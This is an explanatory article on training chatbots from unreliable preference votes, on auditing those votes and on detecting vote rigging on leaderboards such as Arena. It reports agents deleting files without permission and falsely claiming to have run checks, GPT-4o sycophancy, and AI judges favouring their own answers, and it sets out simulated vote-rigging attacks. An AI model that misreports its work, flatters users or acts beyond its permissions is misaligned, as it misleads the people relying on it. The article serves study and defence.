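# Training language models on unreliable human preference ratings: risks and safeguards

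## How ratings become a training signal

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on judgements of its answers by people called raters. Most often, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is called a vote. Some raters work for pay under supervision. Others are anonymous visitors to public websites, or chatbot users who click a button in passing. Many votes from these last two groups are careless, uninformed or fraudulent.

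Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and she sees two answers. One is short and plain. It warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys, and advises her to ask a pharmacist. The other is warm and neatly laid out, but wrongly says the drugs do not interact. She skims both and votes for the second. In the data, her vote looks the same as a doctor's considered choice. Training on it pushes the model very slightly towards giving friendly but wrong medical advice.

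### From a vote to a changed model

The record of a vote holds the prompt, the two answers and the winner. To turn a pile of such records into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every competitor i a score sᵢ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

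The formula has two uses. On a leaderboard, it gives each language model a single score. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranked more than 50 models this way. In training, the formula applies to individual answers, almost all of which are new and have no existing score. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, to predict how highly raters would score any given answer.

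For each recorded pair, the reward model produces two scores, the formula converts the gap between them into a probability for the vote, and training adjusts the model to make that vote more probable. The less probable the vote was beforehand, the larger the adjustment. If the careful answer about ibuprofen is already 2 points ahead, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning each vote. Another vote for it then pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12, while a hurried vote for the wrong answer pushes them together with a force of 0.88, so one mistaken vote cancels about seven correct ones. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where these forces balance, which is where the predicted probability equals the actual share of votes. The careful answer's lead settles at 2 if it gets 88 of every 100 votes, but at only 0.4 if it gets 60.

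The effect of raters' mistakes therefore depends on the kind of mistake. If some raters click more or less at random, their random error narrows the careful answer's lead but leaves it in front, and the developer can still measure the lead with enough votes. If most raters make the shared error of mistaking warmth for accuracy, the careful answer falls behind, and collecting more votes only gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong ranking.

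Once trained, the reward model stands in for the raters. In reinforcement learning the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, over and over. The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that raters saw, however, and its scores for anything stranger are close to guesswork. Hard enough training will find answers that score well only because the guess was wrong. Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

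objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence.

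The penalty limits how far the trained model moves from the starting model, but not whether it moves toward better or worse answers. Even with the penalty, a modest majority among raters can become nearly uniform behaviour. For example, if 60 of 100 raters prefer the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, the reward model scores it 0.4 higher than the careful answer. If the starting model gives the reassuring answer one time in five and the careful answer otherwise, then with β at 0.1 the objective is highest when the trained model gives the reassuring answer more than nine times in ten.

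Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, is a shorter route to the same goal. Its inventors noticed that the objective above has an exact solution. In that solution the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt depends only on how much more, or less, probable each answer has become since the start of training. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and use this as each answer's score:

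score = β × ln(probability under trained model / probability under starting model)

The two scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the language model directly, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. β serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but without a separate reward model, developers lose the chance to test one on questions with known answers before using it to train the language model.

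### Three sources of ratings

The formula gives every vote the same weight, whoever cast it. On public evaluation platforms, anyone can visit the website, compare models' answers and vote. Visitors write their own prompts, so some know exactly what a good answer would contain, while others ask because they do not know. Nobody gives them instructions or reviews a vote as they cast it. In June 2025, LMArena (now Arena) presented the lack of pay as a strength, arguing that its votes are high-quality because they come from genuine interest. Such interest is a fair reason to expect most visitors to vote honestly, but a weaker reason to expect them to check a claim about a drug interaction. Many also cast too few votes for anyone to judge their reliability. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described, about 90,000 users had cast some 243,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

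User signals are feedback given inside a product, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two drafts of a reply. Users come to get something done, and most never leave feedback, so the signals over-represent the pleased and the annoyed. A thumbs-up also doesn't compare the reply with another, and it shows that someone liked the reply but not whether the reply was true. The developer can see an account's history, which visitors to a public site may not have, but nobody reviews each click. OpenAI used thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

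Paid annotators work to written instructions, and their employer can test them, have a second person repeat their work, and dismiss them. They can also get bored, and they judge prompts they did not write and may not care about. Free votes are appealing in large part because expert annotators are expensive. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, put the price of doctors, lawyers and PhDs from the labelling company Mercor at $60 to $200 an hour and contrasted them with Arena's millions of unpaid evaluators.

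### Arena in late 2026

Arena is the best-known public evaluation platform. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because they saw no way to get so many people to grade by one standard. The visitor can pick a winner, declare a tie, mark both answers as bad, or keep chatting until a difference appears. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal affect the official rankings. Visitors may vote as often as they like. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model needs at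 least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into blind comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes along with the ones from visitors who seek a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two biases in the new votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry calculation. It can correct for these biases because it records which answer was on the left and who made each model, but it has no comparable record of which answers were true.

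In June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day, gave a figure much lower than the vote count, "more than 10 million" side-by-side evaluations, but the two figures may measure different things. Both are many times the 240,000 votes Arena had in early 2024.

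Arena earns money through AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 its revenue had reached an annualised $100 million, though Constantin notes that customers pay by consumption and the income does not recur automatically. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures jointly led a round that raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of Arena's revenue thus comes from the developers it ranks. This gives outsiders a reason to want the underlying data, only part of which Arena publishes, although the payments are not evidence of favouritism.

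Arena has also been moving beyond votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July it added a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference, and it introduced automatic scores for use while votes on a new model accumulate. By 22 November Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. The index combines task completion, users' praise and complaints, how well a model responds to correction, and how reliably it uses the command line.

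The Alignment Index followed on 8 October. It checks agents' work for unauthorised actions, false attribution, and claims to have finished something that the agent never did. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that models improved from one generation to the next, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not. A user who trusts the agent's report would miss such a false claim, so their vote could not reflect it.

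These measures also have errors. Arena rebuilt two of them in the autumn of 2026, according to the changelog. The score for taking correction had given no credit to models that got things right the first time, while models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn points. The score for command-line work had the same flaw, and Arena now uses a language model to decide what counts as a failure there. AI judges are also biased. In September, Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

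Yupp, a rival founded in 2024, did pay its raters, in credits they could exchange for cash, and hoped to sell the resulting data to AI developers. It announced its closure on 31 March 2026. *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reported that Yupp had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, and that the company blamed too little demand for its product. The closure is therefore weak evidence on whether paid votes are better or worse than free ones. Payment does change the fraud problem, because each vote is then worth money to the person who casts it.

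### Three ways a platform can shape a model

The simplest way is to train on the votes. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models, and it has released sets of votes to the public. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had itself used 5 million votes, combined with scores against written criteria, to train image generators. One of them rose to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard. Because Arena voters supplied both the training data and the ranking, the result is good evidence that the method captures their taste, but it doesn't show whether people elsewhere would agree.

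A developer can also use the votes to choose which finished version of a model to release, even if no votes enter the training data. Arena lets companies test several unreleased versions under codenames, gives them the results privately, and publishes scores only for versions that are released. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, drew attention to this private testing of multiple versions.

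Part of the problem is luck. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. Arena labels a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which helps correct for luck. But new votes don't remove the advantage a version gained by suiting the tastes of Arena's voters, because it will still suit them.

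Developers can aim at those tastes without using any votes of their own. Published data and years of leaderboard results give them a good idea of what wins, including the length, layout and tone of an answer, and they can write instructions for paid annotators or choose training examples to match. This works even when the prompts are new, because a liking for confident, well-formatted replies carries over from one prompt to the next. LMArena argued in 2025 that planning for the test was impossible because around 70% of its users' prompts were new each month, but new prompts only prevent a model from memorising answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that Arena standing may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. The best-known case is Llama 4. The software developer Simon Willison recounted that the version that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta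 released.

A developer that says it never trains on public votes has therefore ruled out only the first of these influences. Someone judging that developer would also need to know how many versions it tested on the platform, how the scores affected its choice among them, and what it told its own annotators to reward.

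## Auditing the ratings

Before training on a set of votes, a developer needs to decide what counts as a wrong vote, then find out what share of the votes are wrong and in which way. Ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, so a vote for a reply that denies the interaction is a mistake, even if that reply is more pleasant, but no fact settles which of two birthday poems is better. Visitors to public platforms vote on both kinds of question with the same buttons. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that Compar:IA, a French government-backed platform, describes its ranking as a measure of preference and not of accuracy. Problems arise when a developer trains on such votes as if they measured both preference and accuracy.

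### Four kinds of bad vote

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three kinds of bad vote on public platforms. Apathetic votes come from visitors who want free access to a model and click without judging the answers. Adversarial votes come from people trying to push a particular model up the leaderboard. Arbitrary votes come from honest visitors when neither answer to their question is clearly better.

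One study tested how much apathetic voters affect the Arena ranking. It took 55,000 public votes covering 64 models, treated them as correct, replaced a share of them with random votes and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models it tracked, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th with 10% of votes randomised, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. With 1% randomised, no model moved more than two places.

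The two large moves went in opposite directions, as one would expect from votes that favour no model. They happened mostly because these models were rated close to their neighbours and each had few votes. All three together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. More votes would shrink such shifts. The 10% share of votes that favour no model is also an assumption, because Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of ordinary visitors from which to estimate the real share.

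To cast adversarial votes, an attacker must first recognise the favoured model behind its anonymous label. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker is the model's own developer, who can calculate the probability of each word of an answer under that model. Their detector counted how many of the words were among the likely ones. It correctly identified 91% to 100% of the three models' answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to them. When votes for the favoured model made up 10% of the data, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. Because these votes all favour the same model, their effect does not average out. In October 2024 the researchers also got 100 automated queries past the live site's bot checks, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results.

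Their test of arbitrary votes used people who were trying hard. Four computer science undergraduates judged answers from four language models to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They had unlimited time, could ask the researchers for clarification, and rated each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. The researchers measured agreement with kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

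κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Across five qualities and four pairings of models, the students' κ ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and five of the twenty values were negative.

Four students are a small sample, but the result casts doubt on finding careless raters by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. On an open question, a careless vote looks just like an honest difference in taste. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing raters' overall rankings of models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They also argue that arbitrary votes are informative, because an even split indicates that two models are about equally good. That is true of a leaderboard, but in training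 the developer has to rely on such votes cancelling out.

Their scheme leaves out a fourth kind, the sincere but uninformed vote. The woman with the sore back may read both replies slowly and want the truth, yet be unable to tell which reply contains it. Many voters probably do want the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But wanting accuracy does not enable people to check for it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer.

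Uninformed votes are hard to spot from raters' behaviour. Raters who cast them may take their time, vote consistently and agree with others who are missing the same fact.

### Random error and shared error

Apathetic votes are the plainest source of random error. Suppose informed raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and 20% of all votes are coin flips. A's share of the vote is then:

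0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

If random votes reduce option A's share from 70% to 66%, A still wins, but the developer needs about two-thirds more votes to be as sure of its lead. Collecting them may take a few extra days on a busy platform. A developer who knows what share of the votes are random can also calculate the original 70% from the 66%.

Now suppose the comparison turns on a fact that 60% of raters cannot check, and all of them pick the longer answer, which is wrong. The other 40% are right 90% of the time. The right answer gets:

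0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36

Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 cuts the margin of error from about 9 percentage points either way to about 1. A cautious developer might still hesitate after 100 votes, but after 10,000 the wrong answer looks like a clear winner.

This result comes from everyone's guesses leaning the same way, not from ignorance alone. If the same 60% had guessed at random, the right answer would have received 0.36 + 0.30, or 66%, as in the coin-flip example. With these numbers, the wrong answer wins if more than 44% of raters lean towards it.

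The flip rate, written ε, is the share of votes that record the opposite of the correct preference. If A is better, ε is 34% in the coin-flip example and 64% in the example where most raters are swayed by length. Collecting more votes helps only while ε is below 50%.

An average over the whole dataset can hide questions where ε crosses this threshold. If ε is 15% on nine-tenths of the questions and 64% on the rest, the average is about 20%, which looks tolerable, but the votes on that last tenth train the model to prefer the wrong answer. An auditor therefore has to find out which questions the mistakes fall on as well as how many there are.

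### What expert checks have found

Chiang and colleagues checked visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, the platform they built, against expert judgments. They drew 160 random comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Visitors' votes matched an expert's 73% to 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama pairs and 79% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, and most of the remaining gap between visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

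The visitors' figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model. Visitors chose it in 81.2% of the comparisons with Llama, and one of the experts chose it in 89.4%. Two people who picked it that often without reading a word would agree this often:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.75

The visitors and one expert agreed 72.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. In the other three comparisons between visitors and experts, agreement was 74% to 83%, where chance would give 67% to 73%. These chance figures treat every vote as a win or a loss, and counting ties would lower them somewhat. Even so, the check is much better evidence that visitors could recognise the stronger model overall than that they picked the better answer in any given case. Recognising the stronger model overall is enough for a leaderboard, but a reward model learns from the individual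 votes.

Search Arena, a part of the platform for models that search the web and cite their sources, is a more demanding test. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 100 of its comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the sample is small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 59% to 77%.

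To find out what attracted votes, the same researchers had a language model split each answer in about 800 conversations into claims and check whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalised scale, either figure raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

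These are correlations, and voters may have preferred answers full of irrelevant citations for other reasons. But the pattern is what one would expect if voters noticed citations without opening them. If so, the voters share an error, and a model trained on their votes would learn to add citations whether or not they support anything.

The most critical audit is by Surge AI, which reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI also says that Arena voters decide in two seconds, but gives no measurements to support this. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells expert ratings and, in 2026, launched a rival leaderboard on which experts grade the answers.

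If the 500 votes were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52% disagreement rate is about 4 points. But Surge did not explain how it chose them, and a reviewer looking for bad votes will find many among millions. Surge also did not explain how it counted ties, which affects what the 52% means. If every vote had to name a winner, coin flips would produce 50% disagreement, so Arena's visitors would be doing no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% agreement on Search Arena. If Surge's reviewers instead chose among Arena's four buttons, and a tie set against a win counted as a disagreement, random clicking would produce about 75% disagreement, and 52% would mean that the visitors and Surge agreed moderately well.

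Experts sometimes disagree with one another, which limits how closely any crowd could match them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. People also sometimes change their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The limit on agreement depends on the material, since human raters reached nearly 80% agreement on the 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), even with ties allowed.

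| Comparison | Sample | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors and experts (Chiang and colleagues) | 160 per pairing | 73–83% | 67–75% |
| Experts with each other, on the same votes | 160 per pairing | 79% and 90% | 76% and 79% |
| Search Arena visitors and experts (Miroyan and colleagues) | 100 votes | 68% | 50% |
| Arena visitors and Surge AI | 500 votes | 48% | 25–50%, depending on ties |
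| Experts with each other, on research reports | 5,651 pairs | 71% | 50% |
| The same people three days later | 75 pairs | 68% | unknown |

This assessment leaves out Surge's figure until its method is known. The other results indicate that visitors' votes carry information, though much less than the raw percentages suggest. A 68% match with experts is less concerning given that experts judging other material matched each other only 71% of the time. But all these figures are averages over many topics, so most visitors could still be wrong on a particular cluster of questions.

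### A few votes can decide first place

Some votes also matter far more than others. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its winner. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and recalculated the ranking exactly.

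Researchers moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first on Chatbot Arena by removing two of 57,477 votes, its losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On the platform's arenas for images, web development and search, removing between 0.09% and 0.25% of the votes changed the winner. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that nobody can know what those two voters were thinking, but "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

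The researchers chose the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the winner. Using the same method, they found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games could change the top-ranked NBA team. The two-vote result shows that the two leading models were practically level, so ranking first meant very little, but it is not evidence that 0.003% of bad votes would spoil a model trained on the data.

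MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was more robust. Changing its winner took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the questions and the raters. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a near-tie at the top is less likely with fewer competitors.

An auditor can use the method to find votes that deserve a second look. The method processes about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. Because it is designed to select unusual votes, the auditor should exclude them from any estimate of the overall error rate.

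### Running an audit

The sample has to be random and should come from the votes that will enter training, after any filtering. Sampling raters instead would give someone who voted once the same weight as someone who voted a thousand times. With 400 votes, the margin of error on the overall figure is at most 5 percentage points. But a topic that makes up 5% of the data would contribute only about 20 of those votes, too few to say much about it. The auditor should therefore draw extra votes from small but risky topics such as medicine, then weight each topic by its true share of the data when calculating the overall figure.

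The votes should also come from one period, because raters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Old "both are bad" votes are therefore harder to interpret than old votes that chose one answer over the other.

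Experts then judge the sampled pairs again. They should know the subject and have time to check facts, and they should not see the original vote or the models' names. Shuffling which answer appears on the left keeps the audit from repeating a bias toward one side. The experts also need a "cannot tell" option because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. The auditor must decide how to count ties before seeing any results. One workable rule, used in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), is to count a tie as half a win for each answer and keep "both bad" as a separate outcome.

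*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, audited its crowd labels by having an expert relabel 120 items, a tenth of the test set, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the items, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Votes on chatbot responses are harder to audit because a prompt on a public platform usually gets only one vote, so there is no majority to correct one person's mistake. Even unanimous voters could be wrong if they all lacked the same fact.

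At least two experts should judge each pair independently. If each judgement takes four minutes, two experts need about 53 hours in total to judge 400 pairs. At the $60 to $200 an hour that Sacra reported for specialists, that costs $3,200 to $10,700, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model on bad data. Hard medical or legal questions would take longer.

Having two experts lets the auditor make the comparison recommended in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025): how well the crowd agrees with the experts, set against how well the experts agree with each other. It also allows a rough correction for the experts' own mistakes. Let d be the share of votes an expert disagrees with, and e the expert's own error rate. If the questions have right answers and the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the voters', the flip rate is:

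ε = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the experts disagree with 25% of the votes and with each other on 20% of the pairs. If the experts are equally reliable, each is wrong about 11% of the time, and the flip rate is about 18%, lower than the 25% disagreement rate. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes as the voters, the true flip rate is higher than this estimate.

Every agreement figure should be reported with the agreement expected by chance. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but κ was zero because someone who accepted everything without looking would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. Their agreement does not show whether either could recognise a bad item. Similarly, an audit made up mostly of pairs between a strong model and a weak one shows little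 about how well raters judge close calls.

The auditor should then break the results down by topic and by how easily a voter could have checked the answer. In the study of research reports, even the experts agreed more on law and regulation (κ = 0.50) than on the arts (κ = 0.35). A voter can check some code immediately by running it, while a claim about a drug interaction takes a pharmacist to judge. Where no right answer exists, reporting how opinion divides makes more sense than calculating a flip rate.

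To help distinguish carelessness from shared error, an auditor can estimate carelessness from pairs where one answer is plainly broken, for instance because it is blank or in the wrong language. Nobody needs expertise to vote correctly on these pairs. A random click picks the better answer half the time, so if 5% of votes go to the broken answer, that suggests about 10% of votes are random. The share of careless votes on ordinary pairs may be higher, since even an inattentive rater may notice a blank reply.

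To look for shared error, the auditor can compare pairs in which the worse answer is longer with pairs in which it is shorter. If length doesn't affect the mistakes, the flip rate ε should be about the same in both groups. If ε is 45% where the worse answer is longer and 15% where it is shorter, voters are probably mistaking length for quality, though the auditor should check that the two groups cover similar topics. The same comparison works for citations, a confident tone or agreement with the user.

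## Detecting fraudulent votes

A vote is fraudulent if the person casting it is trying to deceive whoever will use it. Random audits are a poor way to find such votes. If someone slips 1,000 false votes into a set of 5 million, an audit of 400 votes has only about an 8% chance of including one of them. Yet 1,000 votes can be enough to move a model up a public ranking. A platform has to look for patterns across accounts, and it helps to know who would have a reason to cast fraudulent votes.

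### Who gains from false votes

Developers have an obvious motive to cast fraudulent votes, because a high place on Arena's leaderboard is good advertising. They can also recognise their own model's answers more easily than an outsider can. But the complaints about private testing and Llama 4 are not about false votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google, Berkeley and three other universities, includes a note from the platform that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. This is weak reassurance, since a successful attempt might go unnoticed. Fans of a company might also cheat on its behalf, but there is no documented case of that either.

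People who bet on the leaderboard can make money from it directly. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a company having the best AI model on a certain date. According to DeFi Rate, both markets will settle their December 2026 contracts on Arena's text leaderboard, two hours apart on the last day of the month. Raab (2025) put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025. According to Struct, a single contract on whether xAI would lead at the end of November 2025 drew 1,302 traders and $514,000 in trading volume.

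Much of the profit is made honestly. Raab describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by noticing that other people were misreading a ranking site. But an anonymous poster claimed online to have made at least $10,000 by rigging Arena votes and betting on the result. The platform replied that it filters out such votes without the voter noticing. Commenters pointed out that it had not said whether it had filtered out the poster's votes.

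Contracts that settle on one reading at a known time have caused problems in other markets. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a working paper on about 16,000 five-minute Bitcoin contracts. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on a Bitcoin exchange in the last seconds before settlement, and estimated that these shifted $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. An Arena score is harder to move at the last moment because it rests on thousands of votes from earlier weeks, but a small change in score could still reverse the order of two nearly tied models. Arena now gives every model a unique rank and shows the uncertainty separately as a range of possible ranks. A bet that settles on the rank alone can therefore be decided by a lead too small to be meaningful.

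Paid raters have a simpler motive, because they earn as much for a careless or copied judgement as for a careful one if nobody notices. Their fraud is the best-documented kind.

### Two simulations of vote rigging

Two studies from early 2025 estimated how many false votes it takes to change Arena's rankings. In both, researchers replayed about 1.7 million past votes and added simulated false ones, without casting any on the live site.

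The Google and Berkeley team assumed that an attacker could recognise the favoured model's answers 95% of the time, a figure they had reached in tests on 22 models. Among the top five models, moving a model up one place took between 322 and 1,236 false votes, and moving the fifth model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had received fewer honest votes and needed about 30% as many false ones.

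These figures include only votes on comparisons that involve the favoured model. The attacker has to start many more conversations to get enough of these comparisons. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but 45,000 conversations, which gives a platform far more activity to detect.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models also slightly changes where a third one stands. When the researchers used every comparison, hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank, and 20,000 raised it by about ten places on average. Over the same number of conversations, the model rose about four places if the attacker voted only when it appeared, and five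 or six places even if it never appeared.

Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. But the favoured models started at around 92nd of 129 on average, where a gain of ten places matters less than a gain of one place at the top. The simulations also began without the live site's defences, so these results show what an attack could do if nothing blocked it. Arena has many more votes today, but new models may still be easy to move because it can list a model after 1,000 votes.

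### Logins, bot checks and vote limits

No platform can rule out fraud completely, since an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote. The Google and Berkeley team therefore judged each defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack:

cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × cost per action + preparation

An action is a conversation or a vote. With no defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The researchers estimate that the attack would then cost about $440 in total, nearly all of it for preparation.

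Requiring people to log in makes fraud harder, because an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of email addresses or phone numbers, while an honest visitor already has one. However, people may ask different questions or stay away if they are no longer anonymous.

Bot checks, such as puzzles that visitors solve to prove they are human, make each action take more effort. But Zhao and colleagues got automated queries past Arena's checks in 2024, and such checks do not stop people who are paid to vote.

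Limiting the votes from each account forces an attacker to use more accounts. At 20 actions per account, the 45,000 conversations in the example above would need 2,250 accounts. The researchers suggested basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance by setting it at the median. A median limit would be strict, because it would restrict the more active half of honest users, including the most committed voters.

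A platform can also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The researchers estimated that preparing for a new prompt each time would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for 45,000 conversations. This estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues found that software for recognising models still worked on prompts that were new to it, so an attacker may not have to prepare for each one.

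### Comparing one user's votes with everyone else's

These defences make false votes expensive but don't identify them. For that, platforms compare each account's votes with the historical pattern.

Suppose visitors as a whole choose model X in half of its comparisons, and one account has judged 20 comparisons that included X. An honest visitor with average tastes picks X about ten times. The chance that such a visitor picks it 16 times or more is:

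P(16 or more out of 20) = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

Suppose a million accounts have each judged 20 comparisons that include X, and 1,000 of those accounts are fraudulent and always vote for X. A platform that flags every account with at least 16 votes for X will catch all 1,000. But if honest visitors choose X half the time, it will also flag about 5,900 of them, so about six of every seven flagged accounts will be innocent.

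Deleting all the flagged accounts would distort X's share of the vote more than the fraud does. The false votes raise it from 50% to 50.05%, while the deletions would lower it to 49.8%, because the honest users who get flagged are those who happened to choose X most often. The platform could balance this by also flagging accounts that vote against X unusually often, but that would double the false alarms. It would do better to check flagged accounts further, by asking for a login or reading their prompts.

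The platform could instead flag only accounts that chose X all 20 times, which about one honest visitor in a million would do by chance. A fraudster could then avoid being flagged by voting against X once.

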